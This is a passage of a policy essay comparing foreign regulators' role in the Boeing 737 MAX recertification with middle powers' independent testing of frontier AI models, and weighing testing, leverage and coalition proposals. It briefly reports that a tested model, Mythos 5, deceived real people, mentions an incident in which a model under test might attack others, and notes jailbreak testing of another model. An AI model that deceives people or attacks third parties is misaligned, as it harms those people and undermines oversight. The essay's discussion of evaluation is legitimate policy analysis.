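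The team had to determine whether the MAX's flight controls had met the rules and how the FAA could improve certification. The FAA said it would not use the review to decide when the MAX could fly again. Foreign members therefore could not use the team to block the plane's return to service, though their authorities could still keep it grounded in their own countries.

The team met for four weeks in total between May and September 2019 and spent two of them examining Boeing's certification documents. FAA and Boeing staff also briefed the team. US export controls and confidentiality rules for accident investigations kept some information from it, and it could not see what Boeing had told the FAA in briefings on MCAS. The team still had better access than most evaluators of frontier models get.

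The members made 12 main recommendations, which did not have to be unanimous. Some of the most important ones asked the FAA to:

- assess how each design change affects the whole aircraft and its crew, and decide when an old design can no longer support modern safety rules;
- employ enough experienced engineers to supervise Boeing, and let the Boeing employees who act for the FAA speak to it without fear of reprisal;
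- base assumptions about pilots' reaction times on scientific studies;
- share as much safety information as possible with other countries after an accident.

The FAA adopted some of these ideas, although others had also argued for them. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and strengthened the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The team had also urged the FAA to speed up a rule on analysing system failures that an advisory group had recommended in 2001, and the FAA issued it in August 2024. The House investigation and other inquiries had identified many of the same problems, so it is hard to say how much the foreign members contributed.

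### What Europe and Canada demanded

While the review was under way, EASA refused to let the FAA decide for Europe. On 1 April 2019, it set four conditions for the MAX's return:

- EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself.
- It would complete a broader, independent review of the design.
- Investigators would have to understand both crashes well enough.
- MAX pilots would have to receive adequate training.

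Transport Canada also insisted on validating the changes itself.

Boeing would probably have fixed MCAS without these demands, because it had been revising the software since the first crash. FAA (2022) lists three faults in the original: it relied on one sensor, it could activate repeatedly, and it could move the stabiliser too far. The new version compares both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA was also stricter than before, and refused Boeing's request to leave some electrical wires closer together than the rules allowed.

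Foreign regulators may have had more influence on pilot training. In April 2019, an FAA panel proposed in a draft that pilots receive only computer-based lessons on MCAS. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, publicly called for simulator sessions, as did some American pilots, and Boeing recommended them in January 2020. That September, American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities jointly evaluated the new software and training. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, now requires pilots to train in a full flight simulator before they fly the MAX.

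The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, and Canada and Europe followed in January 2021. The differences between their orders and the FAA's show more clearly what the foreign regulators added. Both regulators let pilots silence the stick shaker, a loud warning that vibrates the control column, by pulling a circuit breaker if a faulty sensor sets it off. The breaker now has a coloured cap to make it easy to find. Europe also temporarily banned using the autopilot for some high-precision landings.

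EASA also got Boeing to agree to develop another source of angle-of-attack data, which would help when the two sensors disagree. In December 2022, Congress required both this and a way to silence false warnings. The deadline for upgrading existing aircraft depends on when the FAA certifies a later version, the MAX 10. American passengers will benefit from changes that European and Canadian regulators had sought.

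Brazil did less on its own, clearing the MAX a week after the United States by adopting the FAA's order, according to AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight*. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, says the FAA's decision came from joint work with Brazil, Europe and Canada. ANAC has an interest in emphasizing its own role, but it did take part in the September evaluation. China waited much longer, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

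### How far the comparison with AI holds

Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil could question Boeing's engineers as equals because those places have their own aircraft makers. The regulators certify new designs regularly and can hire people who have worked on them. Most middle powers have no comparable source of AI expertise, though France, Canada and Britain have some. Open-weight models also let an institute practise on a real system for much less than the price of an airliner.

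Having aircraft makers also gives these countries bargaining power. Airbus, Embraer and Canadian manufacturers need American approval, and Boeing needs approval from European, Brazilian and Canadian regulators, so each authority has a reason to take the others' questions seriously. No comparable exchange exists for frontier models, because Mistral doesn't need American approval before Americans can use its models, nor does OpenAI need French approval to offer its models in France.

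Every country also controls its own airspace. Ethiopia can ban the MAX without Boeing's help, and no airline can secretly keep flying it there. A country has weaker control over a model that people reach through the internet. It can order the developer to stop serving local users, tell internet providers to block the service, or forbid its banks and ministries from using it. But individuals can often get around a block with software that hides their location, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model.

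Such an order can still work if the developer wants to keep the market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. The order relied on European data protection law, and the changes concerned privacy rather than dangerous capabilities. Even so, a country without a frontier developer had effectively grounded a model and obtained changes to the service.

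Outsiders would find it harder to confirm that an AI model is out of use than that an aircraft is grounded. Anyone can see a MAX parked at an airport, but a developer can withdraw a model from sale and keep using it internally. Harm from a model may also be harder to trace than a crash, which leaves wreckage and flight recorders. If a criminal uses a model to write a better scam, the bank that loses money may never find out that a model was involved, let alone which one.

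Frontier models do share the MAX's problem with derivatives, because a developer may present a new version as a small update even though small changes can matter a great deal. An evaluator that tested only the first version of Claude Mythos Preview would have missed the newer version's success on AISI's industrial range. Similarly, the FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know that Boeing had extended it.

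Outside expertise achieved little before the crashes. Brazil asked for training and Europe noticed a related problem, but both accepted the aircraft. They had the power to refuse it, but until the second crash they lacked the information and suspicion that would have led them to do so. AISI is in almost the opposite position. It tested GPT-6 Astra early and found a danger, but could not keep the model off the British market. The best position would combine AISI's early access with an aviation regulator's power to refuse, but no middle power has both.

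Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, even if it has no aircraft manufacturer. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the inquiries into the crashes of an American aircraft, and the United States took part in both. If an AI agent shut down a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya would have no comparable right to lead an investigation with the developer's cooperation. It would need the agent's logs and details of the model version, and would probably have to ask an American company for them.

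## The dispute over what middle powers should attempt

Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines needed their permission to fly it. Few countries have comparable power over frontier AI developers, and writers on AI policy disagree about what the rest should do. Some think these countries should stop trying to change frontier models and prepare for their effects. Others variously want them to test models, to gain bargaining power first, or to threaten the United States and China with economic isolation.

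### Leicht's argument against steering development from abroad

Many AI safety advocates lobby for laws and treaties outside the United States in the hope of changing what American and Chinese companies build. Leicht addresses them in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which makes the fullest case for stopping.

Leicht argues that foreign rules can change an American company's behaviour when officials negotiate them quietly and the company builds its compliance systems before anyone objects. He thinks European data protection law may have succeeded this way, but AI is now too prominent for that. The US administration watches who regulates its technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice an effective tool, but he expects developers to enlist the US government against any part that becomes too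 burdensome. He has even less hope for treaties, because the UN cannot impose limits that a major power rejects.

Leicht also thinks these efforts do damage. Safety advocates in the United States have to answer the charge that they are importing European rules. Advocates in middle powers lose standing at home when they ask a government to use its limited bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Leicht would rather advocates worked on national AI strategy, protecting workers, and defences against misuse. He expects criminals to target rich middle powers early, because their governments are less prepared. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that middle powers can compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

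The EU has not yet put Leicht's prediction to a real test. The AI Office has asked developers for information, which costs them little. If it ordered an expensive change to a model and the developer complied without Washington intervening, that would show Leicht was wrong about the law.

### What his argument means for testing

Leicht's examples of failure are regulation, lobbying, treaties and threats. A testing institute doesn't ask the United States to accept a foreign rule, so most of his argument doesn't apply to it directly. He also seems to value the people who do this work. In *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), he describes how allied countries could build their own frontier model, and he wants each government to have a team like the British taskforce that became AISI. In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, he said that "with our current evaluation infrastructure",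 companies should not let AI systems improve their successors in a closed loop that outsiders cannot follow. Better evaluation would presumably ease that worry.

Two of his points do apply here. AISI made its early arrangements with developers while few politicians were paying attention, and the White House intervened in 2026 once models that could hack became a political issue. An institute also hires from the small group of specialists who could otherwise strengthen a country's defences.

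OpenAI has said that AISI's reports led to engineering fixes. This counts against the broadest version of Leicht's claim, that outsiders can no longer affect frontier systems. He could reply that the fixes were to safeguards, and that no foreign tester is known to have changed a decision to train or release a model.

Schwab and colleagues found that middle powers have mostly made Leicht's pivot already, since the great majority of their rules cover purchasing, public services, online platforms and banks. Oladimeji, writing from Nigeria in an online forum, rejects the choice between national and global aims, arguing that a Nigerian official who understands how AI can be misused can protect Nigerians and also contribute more to international talks.

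### The case for independent measurement

Supporters of testing can argue that developers and powerful governments often lack facts about frontier models, or keep them private, and that someone else should uncover those facts. This argument doesn't depend on a small country being able to give OpenAI orders.

AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra, for example, revealed a danger that OpenAI's headline comparison did not show. Governments can be secretive too. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and right had asked for its release. RUSI objects that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who may use frontier models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

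An independent tester can also compare companies. Every incident-reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires a company or public body to report only on what it controls. No law or guideline in their sample assigns anyone to combine the reports, so a failure that affects several companies' models could go unnoticed. AISI might catch such a failure because it tests models from several developers.

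CEPA quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". His support is welcome, but Anthropic gives up little by offering it, because the company chooses which institutes receive its unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. A Chinese developer might disagree, given how much AISI depends on American companies.

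This case would weaken if institutes mostly rediscovered what developers had already published. A researcher could compare each AISI report with the developer's own safety document for the same model and count the important findings that appear only in the AISI report. METR and other private evaluators now working inside companies may reduce that number, since they have better access and may find the same problems first.

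In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) argue that testing models gives a country too little control, even when the testing works. They cite AISI's discovery that Mythos 5 deceived real people during the July tests. Access to the model gave Europeans no say over the training that produced this behaviour, or over the pace of development. They therefore want middle powers to build frontier models together, using techniques that split one training run across data centres in different countries.

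Leicht roughly estimates that such a project would cost $500 billion over four years, mostly from governments. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, and that nobody has demonstrated the newest of these techniques on the largest models. They also acknowledge that a joint project would not automatically be safer. If the project cut testing short to catch up with American companies, their main argument for building it would fail. The partners would also need good evaluators for their own models.

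### Whether testing needs leverage

Another view is that testing changes little unless the testing country has something the developer or its government wants. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The EU's market gives it some leverage. A few other countries are part of the chip supply chain, which Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) considers a possible source of bargaining power.

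The best-known case is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make the chips that Nvidia designs, and South Korean companies supply the fast memory that goes with them. Frontier developers buy or rent the finished hardware.

A country that supplies chipmaking equipment would find it hard to use that position to get a model fixed. If Dutch testers found a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model, the Netherlands could threaten to stop exporting ASML's machines. But a ban would hurt TSMC first and then all of Nvidia's customers, including OpenAI's rivals. TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it already has, so OpenAI might not notice a shortage for a long time. OpenAI would also have good reason to doubt a threat so far out of proportion to one flaw.

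The United States could also retaliate. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers might lead Washington to restrict advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or put pressure on security relationships. It therefore advises middle powers against using their positions in the supply chain as threats. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, called export controls on ASML's machines a "desperation move". By June 2026 he thought a coalition building its own model would probably have to do some "dealing and threatening" over such supplies to get the chips it needed.

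Smaller forms of leverage are easier to use. Brookings recommends that middle powers commit to joint public purchasing, especially for hospitals, power grids and other critical services, where buyers care about security as well as price. If those buyers required an independent test, a developer that failed it would lose sales.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes "compute for access", in which a country hosts data centres for a developer in return for guaranteed use of its models. He told 80,000 Hours that a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years would be a good basis for such a deal. The deal would give the developer a reason to lobby Washington against cutting the country off. Leicht expects these deals to secure the models that ordinary American customers can buy. For restricted models, the country would also have to meet American security standards, including checks on ties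 to China. A government could ask for early testing in the same contract, though Leicht does not suggest this.

South Korea's experience is a problem for the leverage view. The country has memory chips, a testing institute and a binding law on evaluation, yet its institute did not receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026. Britain's institute, AISI, did receive it, although Britain has no comparable place in the supply chain. The blogger tomsmilton argues the reverse of the leverage view in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, saying that founding AISI early gave Britain international leverage. But Britain is also a close American ally with useful intelligence agencies, so AISI's access doesn't show that skill alone is enough. Better evidence against the leverage view would be a developer repeatedly fixing flaws reported by an institute in a country such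 as Kenya or Chile.

### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, propose a far more forceful use of leverage. They want middle powers to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that the first country to automate AI research could gain a permanent advantage over all others. In their view, middle powers would then have to ally with a superpower and hope that it controlled its AI and respected their independence.

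Under the proposal, countries would sign a binding agreement that took effect once members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research were too dangerous and how to punish each breach. Penalties would rise from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to act in self-defence.

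The population requirement may be harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea together produce roughly 30 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would need India or several other populous countries.

Leicht calls the proposal honest about what it would take to stop American development from outside, but thinks getting governments to agree to it would be almost impossible. The plan would be hard to back out of, and any member could gain a great deal by defecting.

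An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose preventing superintelligence is worth 100 to each member, membership costs each one 20 in lost trade, and the United States offers a deal worth 10 to any member that leaves. If the coalition will succeed without a particular country, that country gets 80 by staying and 110 by leaving. If the coalition will fail even if the country stays, it gets −20 by staying and 10 by leaving. It does better by leaving in both cases. It should stay only if the coalition would fail without it, because it would then get 80 by staying and 10 by leaving.

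The trade restrictions partly address this. If they reduced a departing country's payoff by 40, it would get 70 by leaving a successful coalition, less than the 80 it would get by staying. But the restrictions deter a country from leaving only if it expects the remaining members to hold together. A government that expected them to give in would still want to leave first to get the best terms.

Leicht's own plan for a joint frontier model has the same weakness. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and suggests that members make an irrevocable commitment of money at the start. If a smaller coalition, for example one that refused to buy untested models, held together under American pressure, his objection to Conjecture and ControlAI would be weaker. The larger plan would look hopeless if the smaller coalition's members left one by one for private deals with Washington.

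MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China rather than middle powers. The coalition would enforce limits on training by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. An institute that tests finished models could contribute little to these checks, because the banned work would happen before there was a model to test.

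### Testing to protect a country at home

Testing may be worth paying for even if no developer acts on the results, because a government that knows what new models can do has a better idea of which attacks to prepare for. This fits Leicht's advice to work on resilience, so he and the supporters of testing may disagree less than they seem to.

Cyber defence offers the best examples. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated, defenders had until about August to November to prepare before anyone could download a model with similar skills. British financial regulators also issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in 2026. Schwab and colleagues note that banks take such statements seriously because their regulator can raise them at its next review. With test results,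 that regulator could ask more specific questions.

Other governments seem to want this information. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said after the Mythos test that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall was promoting her own department's work, but the interest is plausible. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) points out that most governments lack the data, tools or contacts to prepare for a crisis. It suggests that the Network share information about threats and support cross-border response teams.

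A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted English hospitals and more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Microsoft had released an update that closed the flaw about two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. AISI's advice to defenders after the Mythos test was already sound before Mythos was known. If such warnings don't make organisations install updates faster, the money for testing would do more good spent on installing updates.

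Governments can also read AISI's reports for free, so a country's own tests are most useful for what those reports leave out, such as local languages, local kinds of fraud and the systems its hospitals use. Even countries that choose to depend on one superpower have a reason to keep some testing staff. Chatham House advises them to stay able to monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems, so they can change course if the terms get worse.

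### What AISI could do besides early testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. Besides maintaining Inspect, AISI could help set requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, where the government may want British firms to do the work. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that meet the requirements.

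They say the industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That growth would need many more customers. Certified firms would have little work if British hospitals and power companies kept buying AI systems without asking for independent checks.

They also want AISI to work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on ways to verify claims about AI development and to identify and trace AI agents. This research would be useful whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI shares its next model. The assurance work would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. They also say AISI should not become a research funder, although its Alignment Project already pays for dozens of outside projects.

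### The risks of testing

A developer can use an outside test to make a model look safer than the test showed. When Anthropic disputed the American order in June, it cited the fact that AISI and others had tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That was relevant evidence, but customers may mistake it for certification that the model is safe.

A clean result should reassure people more when the test is more likely to find a serious flaw. Suppose officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has such a flaw. If the testers would find it half the time, a clean result reduces the chance to 25 per cent. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance is still 37.5 per cent. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on outside evaluators' access, information and time can make their results less rigorous. An institute can reduce the risk of false reassurance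 by publishing how long it had, what access it got and what it could not test.

Relying on a company's goodwill for access to its next model also gives an institute a reason to describe problems gently. AISI published a critical report on GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI kept working with AISI afterwards, which is some evidence against the suspicion that AISI softens its findings. That suspicion would be much stronger if AISI's reports became noticeably milder after a company had withheld a model.

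Sharing models with outsiders also gives thieves and spies more places to attack. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* warns of stolen trade secrets and tampering with models. Co-author Louise Marie Hurel says these risks "remain poorly mapped", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. AISI's July incident raised the further danger that a model under test might attack somebody else.

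Finally, testing takes money and people from other kinds of protection. Britain can afford both a large institute and a national cyber defence agency, but many countries cannot. A government that can hire only ten specialists would probably do best to assign most of them to securing hospitals and power companies, and one or two to following AISI's reports and testing public models in local languages.
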